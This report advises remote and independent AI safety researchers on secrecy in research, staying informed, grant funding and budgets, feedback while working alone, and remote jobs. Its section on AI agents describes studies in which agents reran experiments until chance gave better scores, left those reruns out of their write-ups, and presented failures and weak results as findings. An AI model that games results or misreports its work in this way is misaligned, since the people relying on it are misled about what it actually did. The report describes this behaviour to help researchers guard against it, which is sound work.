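Some results go unpublished because writing a good paper takes weeks, and a researcher who expects transformative AI within two years may prefer to run the next experiment. Failed experiments are the least likely to be written up, because the work is the same but the author gets little credit.

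### When withholding makes sense

The case for secrecy is strongest for working methods of breaking a released model's safeguards, since publishing them could help criminals immediately. *On closed-door AI safety research* also defends holding back techniques that would make models more capable, and alarming early results until they have been checked. Published descriptions of bad behaviour may also teach future models to behave badly if they end up in training data, although companies can filter that data.

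However, secrecy leaves other companies releasing models that a hidden technique could have made safer. Outsiders also have to guess what companies are working on, so they may repeat work that a company finished a year ago, or avoid an obvious question because they assume a company is already studying it. The second mistake is worse for the field because nobody does the work. Repeating hidden work at least produces a public result, and a replication with a different setup may catch an error.

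The arguments for secrecy don't apply to most failed experiments. A note that a method didn't work on three models gives away little and could save someone else a month of work. *The benefits of sharing null results*, a survey of scientists in general, found that 28% of those who had published such results in a journal thought this had prevented unnecessary duplication. About 20% had concerns, mostly about their reputation or career. These people had chosen to publish, so their opinions may be more positive than average. In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Aaron Scher proposed that researchers register experiments in advance with a venue that guarantees publication whatever the result. Such a register would also show who is trying what, which would help remote researchers in particular.

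### Problems that need no inside access

A remote researcher can avoid much of the first gap by choosing the right problem. One suggestion is to review the documents that describe how companies want their models to behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They are public and in plain language, so a nurse or a tax lawyer could spot a situation they don't cover. A company can also adopt a suggested paragraph far more easily than a new training method, which its engineers would have to rebuild in their own systems. Employees may find some subjects awkward, such as how a model should respond if its own maker tries to seize power.

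Supporters of the idea advise outsiders to look for gaps rather than argue against decisions the company has already thought through. A reviewer should draft the missing passage, explain which failure it would prevent, and show it to an experienced researcher before sending it to someone at the company.

Outsiders have had some influence. Anthropic's constitution thanks 17 external commenters, including a bishop and a Harvard law professor, but several of the others are prominent AI safety researchers, and the list doesn't show that Anthropic would consider unsolicited comments from strangers. Critics also object that these documents don't address the hardest problem, which is getting a model to follow any instructions reliably once it is more capable than the people checking it. Even supporters of reviewing the documents don't call it the field's top priority.

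Testing the models may be the better project for someone without contacts. Shallow Review's *Model specs and constitutions*, an entry in an online review of safety research, explains that a specification gives researchers a standard for judging how badly a model misbehaves. An outsider can take one rule, write 50 situations in which it should apply, and count how often a released model breaks it. This needs only public access to the model, and the result is useful even if nobody at the company replies. The outsider can't learn from it why the model breaks the rule, because the training details are private.

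Distance from the hubs has one advantage. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who worried that a close-knit community with shared beliefs might over-interpret signs of scheming in AI models. Someone who doesn't depend on that community for friends or work can more easily ask whether the behavior has a simpler explanation.

### A routine for staying informed

A remote researcher can't follow everything, and trying to would leave no time for research. This routine takes just under two hours a week:

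| Activity | How often | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Read one technical and one policy newsletter | Weekly | 30 minutes |
| Watch a recorded talk or join a reading group | Weekly | 60 minutes |
| Call someone working on a similar question | Every two weeks | 30 minutes |
| Call someone who works in a hub | Monthly | 30 minutes |

Keeping up takes about 5% of a 40-hour week but nearly a fifth of a ten-hour one. A volunteer with ten hours a week could keep only the newsletters and the monthly call. Written accounts can stand in for some events. For example, Pariser's *What I Saw Around The Curve* describes at length what insiders discussed at a conference of a few hundred people.

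The calls are most useful because they can reveal what people are prioritizing and what has failed. Good questions include what the other person has stopped working on, which recent paper changed their plans, and what they tried that didn't work. "What's new?" usually gets the same news as the newsletter. Remote researchers shouldn't press company employees for secrets, since an employee could lose their job and will probably stop taking calls. They should also bring something to the call, such as a failed experiment of their own or a summary of a paper the other person hasn't had time to read.

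Before starting a project, it's worth spending about three hours checking whether someone has already done it. A language model with web access can do the first search, and a review like Shallow Review may list the groups working on the topic. Neither will find unpublished work, so the researcher should also send a half-page plan to two people who might have tried the idea and ask whether it failed. In the comments on *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, porby sensibly tells a hesitant newcomer that many people will answer a polite question, and that it is better to let them decide whether they have time. While waiting for replies, the researcher can run a small version of the experiment.

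Searching and asking around before starting a project is easily worth the time for someone working full-time. A 13-week project takes about 520 hours, so even if asking prevents only one wasted project in 50, it saves about ten hours per project on average. A volunteer working ten hours a week over the same period would save 2.6 hours on average, roughly as long as the check takes, so a shorter search and one message would be enough.

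### Signs of being out of date

Duplicated work is the clearest sign that a researcher is missing what people in the hubs know, but it has several possible causes. If a reviewer points to a paper that was public before the project began, the researcher needs to search more carefully or learn the terms others use. If the earlier work was never published, no search would have found it, and the researcher needs to know more people. If someone else published the same idea a month after the project started, the researcher was probably well informed and a little unlucky.

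Other signs that a remote researcher is falling behind appear earlier. The researcher may still be testing models that most people stopped using a year ago, or keep hearing about fellowships after the deadline. People who read their research plans may tell them the question was popular the year before last. It's also a bad sign if every source they read cites the same few authors, because they could take months to learn that opinion elsewhere has changed.

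Keeping a record makes it easier for a researcher to notice that they are gradually falling behind. Each month, they can write down the three most surprising things they learned and when each first became public. If they typically learn things about two weeks after they become public, the routine is working. If it takes four months, they could replace one of their newsletters or find another person to call.

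## Getting paid as an independent researcher

Full-time independent researchers usually live on grants that each cover a few months or a year. For a long time, the obvious place to apply without connections was the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that paid individuals as well as organisations. Its parent, EA Funds, counts more than 820 grants since 2017 worth just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000. The fund closed in August 2026. *Closing the LTFF*, by a departing manager, explains that the managers had other work they thought would do more good. Unusual grants, including some to individuals, had also caused legal difficulties for the charity that housed the fund.

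### Who pays individuals in late 2026

EA Funds has replaced an earlier fund with one that accepts applications at any time from individuals and new organisations. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants typically range from $10,000 to $150,000. The new fund started with only about $1 million, enough for about 23 grants of the earlier fund's average size, but it is trying to raise much more. EA Funds believes the field lacks organisations more than trained people, so someone founding a group may have a stronger case for funding than someone who wants to work alone.

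BlueDot has two grant programmes that suit individuals. *Rapid Grants* offers up to $20,000 for living costs, computing or travel. It has made 1,362 awards worth $4.3 million, an average of about $3,200. *Career Transition Grants* offers larger sums to people moving into the field full-time, and its 84 awards so far average about $63,000.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, offers *Career development and transition funding* to people at any career stage. Most of its example applicants want three months to a year of funding for independent study, a sabbatical or a career change. The program also pays for master's degrees and doctorates, which BlueDot generally does not.

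The funding platform Manifund gives regrantors, people who know the field, their own budgets to distribute. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants between April 2025 and June 2026, totalling about $2 million. Some are tiny, such as $502 to help a researcher travel from China to a conference.

Lightcone Commons, launched in 2026 by the organisation behind LessWrong, lets applicants reach many donors with one application. Evaluators rank the applications, and each donor decides which evaluators to follow. Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* includes a report on the first round, which is worth reading before applying.

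| Funder | Typical size | Time to a decision | Where applicants can live |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot, Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000, average about $3,200 | About 5 days | Anywhere except 23 countries and territories, including India, China and Russia |
| BlueDot, Career Transition Grants | $20,000 to $200,000, average about $63,000 | About 2 weeks | The same |
| EA Funds, Transformative AI Fund | $10,000 to $150,000 | First figures due by the end of 2026 | No stated limits |
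| Coefficient Giving | Depends on the applicant's budget | Aims for 6 weeks | Any country |
| Manifund regrantors | Average about $14,000 | Varies by regrantor | No stated limits |
| Lightcone Commons | Depends on the donors | 2 months after each round's deadline, with a few faster grants | Anywhere, but paying people in India or Russia is nearly impossible |

Smaller sources of funding appear and disappear. According to Manifund's *Find funding fast*, OpenAI researcher Leo Gao had made ten grants of $10,000 by mid-2026 and wanted more unusual, ambitious ideas. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a new platform for grants of $5,000 to $50,000. Its organisers hoped to give out about $1 million a month if their first round went well.

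Applying for some grants is a poor use of a remote applicant's time. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* gives priority to people who want to work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. FAR.AI, according to *Grantmaking*, considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record.

Recent acceptance rates are hard to find. BlueDot publishes the number of awards but not of applications, and neither Coefficient Giving nor EA Funds gives a rate for its current programme. The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report on the EA Forum gave an acceptance rate of 37.4% for January 2022 to April 2023, with a median reply time of 29 days. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) reports 42 grants from 654 applications, or 6.4%, in the blog Astral Codex Ten's open competition for projects of many kinds. Neither rate is a good forecast, because the fund's figure predates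 the recent influx of newcomers and the blog attracts people from far outside AI safety.

### An application from Warsaw

Suppose the Warsaw engineer, who found that an automatic grader had missed persuasion attempts in Polish, wants to spend six months finding out how common the problem is.

The proposal should open with a question that an experiment could answer, such as "How often do the models that grade safety tests misjudge answers in languages other than English?" The engineer should then explain in a sentence or two why it matters. For example, if graders miss harmful answers in Polish, a company will think its model is safer in Polish than it is. Coefficient Giving allows 250 words for the proposal and 250 for a personal statement, which leaves no space for a general introduction to AI risk.

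To show ability, the engineer links to the published replication, the code and the correction. BlueDot looks for recent action, not just an intention to enter the field, and will consider comparable work from elsewhere. An applicant with no safety research might point to a software testing tool that other people use. Writing the application without a language model is safer, because Lightcone Commons tags each application with a score from Pangram, which estimates how much of a text AI wrote.

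The best referee is someone who has watched the applicant work. The engineer could ask a mentor from a remote research programme, or the first author of the original study, who has seen how the engineer responds to criticism. BlueDot may contact a referee if an application looks promising, so the engineer should ask the referee's permission and send them the proposal beforehand.

The budget should show what the money pays for and what it would change. Funders have different standards for the second point. Coefficient Giving looks for people who couldn't otherwise find enough money, or whose existing funding restricts them. BlueDot will also support someone who would make the move anyway, if a grant would let them start sooner or attempt something more ambitious. The engineer can explain that the study would take two years of evening work without a grant.

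The milestones should include a point at which the plan could change. In the first two months, the engineer might label 300 answers by hand in each of three languages and compare the labels with the grader's. If the grader does as well as in English, the engineer publishes that result and spends the remaining time on another kind of safety test. If it does worse, they spend three months trying to fix it and the last month writing up. BlueDot asks applicants for decision points like this and expects plans to change.

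### Why references favour people with connections

Evaluators have many applications and little time, and applicants have an incentive to exaggerate. A reference from a colleague helps because the evaluator knows how freely that colleague praises people. When an unfamiliar lecturer calls an applicant "one of my best students", the evaluator can't tell how strong that praise is.

Regranting deliberately relies on personal knowledge. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that many people have specialised knowledge or contacts that let them notice a few good opportunities. Manifund's *Who we'd like as regrantors* praises Neel Nanda, the interpretability researcher, for finding grants through his mentoring and connections. In May 2026 Nanda gave $19,000 to a project that, judging by its title, came from his own group of MATS fellows. He can judge a mentee's work much better than a stranger's, so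 this may have been an excellent grant, but equally good people he has never met don't get the same chance. BlueDot also tells applicants that its course participants and active members of the AI safety community are more likely to get a Rapid Grant.

Outside applicants can offer work that an evaluator can check without trusting anyone, such as code that runs, a replication that reports its failures, or a public exchange with a critic. A referee the evaluator doesn't know can still help by giving facts instead of praise, such as "They found that our grader had missed 12 of 30 Polish answers."

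A small grant can also lead to a larger one. BlueDot asks recipients of Rapid Grants for a short report within 60 days of finishing, so someone who completes a $3,000 project on time can show the next funder how they used the money. The Transformative AI Fund is a sensible choice for first-time applicants without contacts, because the departing manager of the old fund particularly wanted to preserve a place where people could apply without an introduction.

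### What a researcher-year costs

In its assessment of AI Safety Camp, Arb Research roughly estimated from the Long-Term Future Fund's public database, as of early 2024, that funding a safety researcher for a year cost about $80,000 and that grants involving skill-building averaged $53,000 a year. The camp costs less than either figure per new researcher, but its funding doesn't support anyone after the camp ends.

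Manifund's list includes two more recent grants, each for three months. In August and September 2025, one regrantor gave a total of $20,000 for full-time programming on Inspect, an open tool for testing models. Another gave $32,000 for a career transition into safety research and software engineering. At annual rates, these grants come to $80,000 and $128,000, while MATS's stipend is $60,000 plus expenses. Two grants are too few to show a trend, and either may cover more than living costs. Still, $53,000 now looks low for a year of skill-building in an expensive city.

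The budgets below are for six months' work by one person without dependants. The prices and tax rates are illustrative assumptions, which a real applicant should replace with local figures.

| Six months | Warsaw | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|
| Rent, food and other living costs | $11,100 | $26,400 |
| Health cover | $900 | $3,600 |
| Tax, at 20% and 25% | $3,000 | $10,000 |
| Computing | $3,000 | $3,000 |
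| Travel | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| **Total** | **$21,000** | **$44,000** |
| Per month | $3,500 | about $7,330 |

Applicants who face a 20% tax often just add 20% to their living costs, which is too little. To keep $12,000 after 20% tax, the Warsaw researcher needs $15,000 (12,000 ÷ 0.8). In Berkeley, keeping $30,000 after 25% tax requires $40,000. Both budgets count computing and travel as tax-free, which they aren't everywhere. The Warsaw travel money pays for a visit of a week or two to a hub, and the Berkeley money for one conference. Neither budget includes savings or a pension, and an engineer who leaves a job will probably give up a good deal more in salary.

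At these prices, $44,000 pays for six research-months in Berkeley or about 12.6 in Warsaw. A full year costs $88,000 in Berkeley and $42,000 in Warsaw, and both of Arb's averages fall between those figures. A funder who cares only about results should prefer the Berkeley researcher if living there makes them more than about 2.1 times as productive as they would be in Warsaw.

The largest Rapid Grant, $20,000, would pay for nearly six months in Warsaw but less than three in Berkeley, though few people get close to that much. Credits like those from Thinking Machines could cover most of the computing cost in either city.

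### When the money stops

If a six-month grant ends and the next begins two months later, the researcher goes unpaid for a quarter of those eight months. To cover the gap, the Warsaw researcher would need to ask for about $5,000 more and the Berkeley researcher about $13,300 more, including tax.

Slow decisions make funding gaps more likely. One reader calculated that applicants to Lightcone Commons would wait two to five months. Oliver Habryka, who runs it, replied that after the first round the average wait would be closer to two months, and that he hoped to switch to monthly rounds in early 2027. Even so, someone on a six-month grant should apply for the next one by the end of the third month, when they may have few results to show.

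Funders can also change their plans at short notice, however good a researcher's work is. In December 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund (2024) announced a grant round for early 2025, but by February it couldn't make grants that ran past that August. In 2025, after a pause in its grantmaking, EA Funds told individuals to expect slower replies. A year later the fund closed.

Grants don't come with employment rights. Under BlueDot's agreement, the recipient of a Career Transition Grant is not its employee, worker or contractor, so BlueDot owes them no sick pay or holiday. Grant terms can also rule out paid work on the side, which would otherwise provide some security. BlueDot does not allow Career Transition grantees even a part-time job, and those who find a full-time one must return the unspent money. Coefficient Giving asks people to report any other income and may reduce their grant.

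Depending on the country, tax authorities may treat a grant as income, a scholarship or a business payment. BlueDot leaves grantees to find their own tax advice and, as a British organisation, does not issue the forms that Americans normally use to report income. A researcher in Berkeley who wrongly assumed the grant was tax-free could owe $10,000 after spending it, so an hour with an accountant is worth paying for before setting the budget.

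International payments can fail altogether. An India-based researcher asked Habryka whether Lightcone Commons could buy research as a service instead of making a grant. The researcher argued that India's law on foreign contributions, which makes charitable grants difficult, exempts payments for services in the ordinary course of business. Habryka called this a fair point and promised to look into it. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* still warns that grants to people in India are unlikely. Coefficient Giving accepts applicants from any country, so it is probably the best first choice for researchers in India.

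Donors face legal limits too. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* explains that a donor-advised fund, a charitable account with tax advantages, can pay an individual only through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives the money and passes it on. Lightcone Commons provides a fiscal sponsor when it judges the work to be charitable, so the researcher doesn't have to find one alone.

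Independent researchers have fewer separate sources of money than the list of funders suggests. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz accounted for about $15 million of the roughly $24 million tentatively planned for Lightcone Commons' first round. Moskovitz also funds Coefficient Giving. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving announced that it would review career applications jointly with BlueDot for several weeks, so one poor impression could have hurt an applicant at both.

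The donors' wealth may also fall at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, considers a crash in which the leading AI companies lose perhaps 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are heavily exposed to it. One person he consulted reported an AI model's estimate of a 10% chance and would have guessed higher. Another suggested that safety funding might matter less after a crash, but grantees would still need to pay rent. Researchers can prepare by saving several months' expenses and keeping in touch with a former employer.

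### Funding people or projects

Some people in the field argue that funders should give long-term support to people rather than projects. Research plans go out of date quickly, and a funder can often judge a person better than a plan. Coefficient Giving gave Bryce Cai, a former startup founder, a grant to move into technical AI safety, and Cai planned to start with introductory projects. When SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, offered an internship, Cai dropped the plan to accept it, with Coefficient Giving's support, and the internship became a full-time job. A grant that paid only for the original projects would have made this change harder.

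Longer support would remove gaps in funding and let researchers try questions that take two years to answer. EA Funds warns that applicants who can't get money in time may choose something safer, such as a doctorate or a job that does less good.

A funder who commits to a researcher for three years on little evidence will sometimes choose the wrong person and find out late. Funding one person in Warsaw for three years would cost $126,000, enough to fund six people for six months each. Many independent researchers never find a productive direction, while organisations tend to get steadier work from the people they hire. Defenders of independence reply that much of the best work comes from individuals and very small groups, and that jobs at AI companies have led some alignment researchers to work on making models more capable. Both sides rely mostly on impressions, since nobody seems to have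 compared similar researchers with and without long-term funding.

The objection is weaker for people with a few years of good public work, as Steven Byrnes had when he first got funding. A funder could start with six months, then offer a year, then two or three, and decide on each renewal at least three months before the money runs out. Deciding early would cost the funder very little and prevent most gaps in funding. Funders will find it easiest to make long commitments to people they already know, so those that do should set aside part of their budget for first grants to strangers.

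## Working alone without losing feedback

A grant gives an independent researcher time, but no colleague whose job is to look at the results. An employee who misreads a graph may be corrected the same afternoon, while a researcher working alone at home has to wait for a busy stranger to answer an email, and may never get a reply.

### What isolation does to research

Mistakes last longer when nobody else is checking the work. If an error enters a 13-week project at a random time and the first outside reader sees the work at the end, the error lasts six and a half weeks on average, and the researcher has to redo whatever depended on it. If someone reviews the work every week and has an even chance of spotting the error each time, it lasts about a week and a half on average. That is half a week until the next review, plus an average of one more week for reviews that miss it.

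Slow feedback also makes it hard to tell whether an idea is failing or just needs more time. One independent researcher, who had come close to getting jobs at London organisations, found that testing ideas alone took so long that it was hard to know whether to stick with one or try another. The researcher got feedback only after a lot of asking. This person apparently lived in London, so people can be isolated even in a hub.

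People who work alone can drift towards questions that interest nobody else. *Early lessons about independent exploration* (2024) defines a research field as a community that agrees on a small set of important problems and on methods for attacking them. By that definition, a person can leave the field without noticing. Others lose their sense of direction. *Retrospective 12 months since MIRI* describes how, after a full-time contract at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute ended, the writer didn't know what research would make AI safer or what evidence would settle the question.

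Drifting toward a private question isn't always a fault. One veteran of the field observed that the strongest newcomers nearly always push in a new direction, and that several attempts to get them to lead research along existing lines failed. The veteran thought this was healthy, though discouraging for anyone who hopes more researchers will mean a faster solution. A private question becomes a problem when the researcher can't explain to anyone else in the field what an answer would change.

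Motivation suffers too. *My first year in AI alignment*, about 2022, suggests that many people who try independent research lack structure or information. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes the daily experience of having nobody to say what to work on, whether the day's work is enough, or whether a holiday is acceptable. In a survey of people working on AI safety, 32% reported loneliness or isolation, 68% had difficulty switching off from work, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. The survey covers the field in general, so it can't show how much worse things are for remote researchers.

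According to *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, someone in the Bay Area can work, live and spend weekends with people from the field, which makes an unusual career feel much less lonely. By contrast, a person who had gone back to an ordinary job in Philadelphia found so little understanding there that they described thinking about AI safety at all as "a bit crazymaking".

A lone researcher may also fail to recognise a good result. The Warsaw engineer, for example, could easily have deleted the post about Polish out of embarrassment and never mentioned the faulty grader.

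### People who quit and people who thrived

*Some advice on independent research*, written after about a year of such work alongside a doctorate, warns that outcomes vary widely and that bad experiences put people off. Accounts from people who left support this, although those people mostly blame other things.

t14n became convinced around 2018 that AI safety mattered, spent several years looking for a research or engineering role, and gave up. t14n blamed a personal lack of skill, but also a shortage of funding that leaves few places for "mid-skilled" people. Other fields pay technicians and teachers who make small contributions while they learn. *I'm leaving AI alignment* describes a four-year attempt with nine months of funding, between January 2019 and January 2020. The writer calls funding the main requirement because it makes everything else possible, and says that people in the field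 treated them well. More feedback might have helped either person, but it would not have paid the rent.

*How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* is an older account by a 29-year-old who expected to earn about $90,000 that year, chose every research question and published most of the results on LessWrong. The writer stresses that independence means self-employment, with everything that involves. The clearest recent case is the physicist Steven Byrnes, now a research fellow at Astera, a nonprofit that funds science. His LessWrong profile invites anonymous feedback, which is free and lets a junior reader tell a well-known writer that an argument is wrong. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes reviews his work in 2025 and sets out his plans for 2026, as he had done in earlier years, so readers can object to a plan before he spends a year on it.

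Both thrived after years of publishing where other people could respond. That doesn't prove publishing was the reason, since people with good ideas are more likely to get responses.

### Evidence from engineers who sat apart

Some of the best evidence on feedback at a distance comes from software engineers. Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais (2026), in *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers*, studied a large American online retailer where colleagues must review each change to important code before it goes live. Before the pandemic, some teams at its headquarters sat together, while others had members in two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Which kind of team an engineer joined often depended on whether a nearby desk was free.

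When the offices closed in 2020, teams that had sat together lost more contact than teams that were already apart. Comparing how the two groups changed shows the effect of sitting together, provided that they would otherwise have changed in the same way. The feedback data cover 1,055 engineers and about 174,000 review comments.

While the offices were open, engineers who sat with their whole team received 23.9% more comments on each program than engineers who didn't. Losing that proximity when the offices closed reduced their feedback by 18.3%, or about 1.5 comments per program. Feedback from people outside the team did not change in this way, so differences in the two groups' work probably don't explain the drop. Useful comments made up a disproportionate share of the loss, and about half of it came from follow-up exchanges that no longer happened.

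| Group | What sitting near the team changed |
|---|---|
| New and young engineers | The largest gains in feedback and code quality |
| Women | Separation cost them 38.9% of their comments, against 13.1% for men |
| Engineers neither young nor new | No detectable change in feedback |
| Senior engineers | 0.76 fewer programs a month while the offices were open |

The gains lasted into the office closures, when engineers who had previously sat with their teams were about three percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug. After the firm required three days a week in the office, teams based in the same city introduced fewer bugs than scattered ones, by 1.4 points overall and 2.7 points for new hires. These differences are large, since such bugs occurred in only 3.5% of programs. But reviewing other people's code left senior engineers less time to write their own.

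Being a ten-minute walk from teammates reduced feedback as much as living in another state did. When even one teammate was in another building, people who still sat together exchanged 14.5% less feedback, because the whole team tended to move its meetings to video. An employer who adds one remote researcher to an office team should therefore check whether the others still give each other feedback.

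The results carry over to research only in part. Engineers on split teams still received about eight comments per program, because the firm required reviews. A lone researcher may receive none, and going from a distant reviewer to no reviewer probably reduces feedback much more than going from a nearby reviewer to a distant one. But advice to drop a research question is more awkward to give than comments on code, which are easy to write down, and it may depend more on a relaxed conversation. Emanuel and colleagues cite studies in which academics on different floors or in different buildings wrote fewer papers together, which suggests that distance affects researchers too.

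The average engineer in the study was 29 and had been at the firm for 1.4 years. An experienced researcher who moves home to Denver is more like the senior engineers, who got more done at a distance. A senior engineer who has just switched to safety research counts as a new hire in this comparison.

### Do people do worse research alone?

Many people in AI alignment believe that most researchers do worse work independently than they would in an organisation. The engineers' results make this plausible for newcomers. But comparing the output of independent researchers with that of researchers in organisations would exaggerate the effect of working independently, since some people do so because no organisation hired them.

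Defenders of independence reply that organisations get steady output partly by steering people towards easier problems with visible progress. A researcher who loses traction on a hard question in a company can always find useful engineering to do, and may never return to the question. University labs can also pull people towards prestige. One defender described a promising researcher who had joined a company and was now writing a document to convince colleagues of which research mattered. The defender thought this was better than making models more capable, but worse than the research it had replaced.

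This is a serious objection to judging research by the number of papers. It is a weaker defence of working alone, because the best examples include organisations that had three or four people at the time. A team that small can choose an unfashionable question and still have someone to point out a mistake the same day. The argument supports freedom to choose what to study, and a remote researcher can keep that freedom while working with others.

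The disagreement therefore depends on whether a particular person would choose a better question than an employer would. Newcomers rarely have reason to think they would, and they lose the most by going without feedback. Someone with several years of public work and a question that no organisation will fund has a much better case for working alone.

### What helps

A weekly call with a mentor can provide feedback on both errors and direction. Since follow-up exchanges made up half of the feedback the engineers lost, the researcher should send results the day before and use the call to ask questions about them. Mentoring takes time from the mentor's own work. When senior engineers stopped sitting with their teams, their output rose by 0.58 programs a month relative to other senior engineers, in a firm where people typically wrote two. Independent researchers could include a mentor's fee in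 their grant budget. At an assumed $100 an hour, half an hour a week for six months comes to $1,300, about 6% of the Warsaw budget.

Trading reviews of every draft with a peer is easier to arrange, because each needs the other's feedback. But two friends who always review each other may come to share blind spots, so the retailer's rule is worth copying. Typically one reviewer came from the author's team, and another brought relevant experience from outside it. A researcher could ask a former teammate from a remote programme to read every draft, and someone else to read only the final one.

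Pairs can also work together on code. deco, who came to AI safety from app development and was often the weaker partner in pair programming, had the impression that people learn twice as much when someone demonstrates an unfamiliar concept as when they struggle with it alone. Remote pairs can easily try this by sharing a screen.

In virtual co-working, people join a video call, say what they plan to do, work in silence and report back at the end. This should help most with starting and stopping work, which are hard without colleagues. Participants will catch few of each other's mistakes unless they know each other's projects. Ten minutes for questions at the end would help, since engineers at the retailer often used their short daily meetings to ask for reviews.

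A shared office does more for morale. *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher* describes a first month at home and a second at a desk in a local effective altruism office, and reports that the desk "made a lot of difference". Coworkers forced the researcher to take breaks, listened to frustrations and gave quick feedback. The comparison is weak, because one person's second month might have gone better anyway. But many remote researchers report wanting this experience, and a desk for a month is a cheap way to test it.

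People who share an office need to come in on the same days. Once the three-day rule applied at the retailer, 58% of same-city teams had at least one day a month with everyone present, compared with 1% of scattered teams. A local group of four might agree on Tuesdays and Thursdays. If its members work on unrelated subjects, they will still need technical feedback from elsewhere.

Researchers without a local group can get some of the same company from a working group on a shared problem. Someone from another safety-critical industry recalled regular meetings at which people from different organisations compared how they handled similar faults. The meetings were for solving technical problems, but they also made people feel less alone with the work. For example, four people who build multilingual safety tests could hold similar meetings by video every fortnight.

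Fixed deadlines help when another person is waiting. A workshop's submission date or a slot at a reading group works better than a date in a private calendar, because missing it is embarrassing. Researchers should also use each deadline to decide whether to continue, since otherwise they can meet every deadline on a project they should have dropped.

### What AI agents change

An AI agent can now write the code, run the experiments and search the literature for someone with no colleagues. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. For each paper, the agents had six days, $3,000 in model credits and separate computing resources. They did all the engineering without human help. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results as conference reviewers would and rejected both,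 with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and tested their ideas on small datasets they had made up or hand-picked. They presented weak negative results as real findings and finished with more than half of their credits unspent. The study covered only two papers, the graders knew an AI had written the submissions, and stronger models have appeared since. But a repeat of one experiment with a different model and different software reproduced nearly all the failures.

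The agents also had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A lone researcher who is willing to change the experiment in response to such objections can get useful criticism from AI reviewers at any hour for very little money.

AI models are still weak at deciding what matters. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard that Epoch AI, a research group, expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. A researcher who asks a model whether its own experiment is important may therefore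 get a confident but biased answer.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment from Epoch's October tests in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then treated the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A mistake like this could mislead someone working alone, whereas a colleague would probably have asked why so many answers were blank.

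Other errors are harder to spot. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique that could match one from a recent paper. The best attempt achieved 15% of the paper's gains. Two models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups barely mentioned the reruns or left them out. The models also gave little credit to the earlier methods they borrowed. Researchers can protect themselves by fixing the number of runs in advance, keeping a log of every run and reading the raw outputs. They should also read the closest earlier papers themselves before accepting an agent's claim that an idea is new.

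Agents mainly speed up work that wasn't the bottleneck. In *My trial period as an independent alignment researcher*, coding and running experiments took less time than expected, while choosing the next step and writing up took much longer. If an agent does a week's coding in a day, the researcher has to choose the next step more often, with no more advice than before.

This assessment may soon be out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. The leading models met only 65% of the standard in Epoch's October tests, but Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. A lone researcher should test a new model on a finished project, where they already know which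 result mattered.

### A sample week

This week suits a full-time researcher with a mentor, one regular peer and a desk in a shared office for two days.

| Day | Work | Contact with people |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Write half a page on the week's question, the expected result and what would count as failure; have an agent build the experiment | Send the page to the peer and answer any objections (30 minutes) |
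| Tuesday | Run the experiment from the shared office | Reading group (1 hour) |
| Wednesday | Read 50 raw outputs by hand before looking at the averages | Mentor call, including preparation (1 hour) |
| Thursday | Write up from the shared office | Swap drafts with the peer and discuss both (90 minutes) |
| Friday | Ask a fresh AI session for reasons to reject the draft, then decide which ones are right | Send the mentor and peer a short note on what failed and what comes next (30 minutes) |

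The contact takes four and a half hours, about 11% of a 40-hour week, not counting lunches at the office. A volunteer with ten hours a week could keep a weekly 45-minute draft swap and a fortnightly half-hour mentor call, which average an hour a week. The Monday page is worth keeping in either case, because it stops the researcher from deciding afterwards that they expected whatever happened.

Paid researchers with no office hours should keep their weekends free, because they can easily work every day without noticing that their work is getting worse.

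Regular meetings with a mentor and a peer can still fail to provide useful feedback if the mentor is too polite to criticize and the peer is too busy to read the work closely. A researcher who has gone a month without anyone disagreeing with them should show the work to someone new.

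## Finding a remote job

A salaried job provides steady pay and colleagues who have a reason to check each other's work, which independent researchers often lack. But only about one in eight advertised AI safety jobs is open to people living anywhere in the world, and most of those are in operations.

### How many posts are remote

*Jobs*, an online board for AI safety and related causes, gives a location for each job. Employers posted 48 AI safety jobs there between 20 February and 6 March 2026, according to a hand count that excludes fellowships, grants and courses. Research engineers count as researchers. A job with a remote option counts as remote even if it also lists an office, and a job in several cities counts under the San Francisco Bay Area if that is one of them.

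| Location | Research | Engineering | Policy | Operations and management | Communications and fundraising | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| London | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Other cities | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 16 |
| Remote, worldwide | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Remote, United States only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
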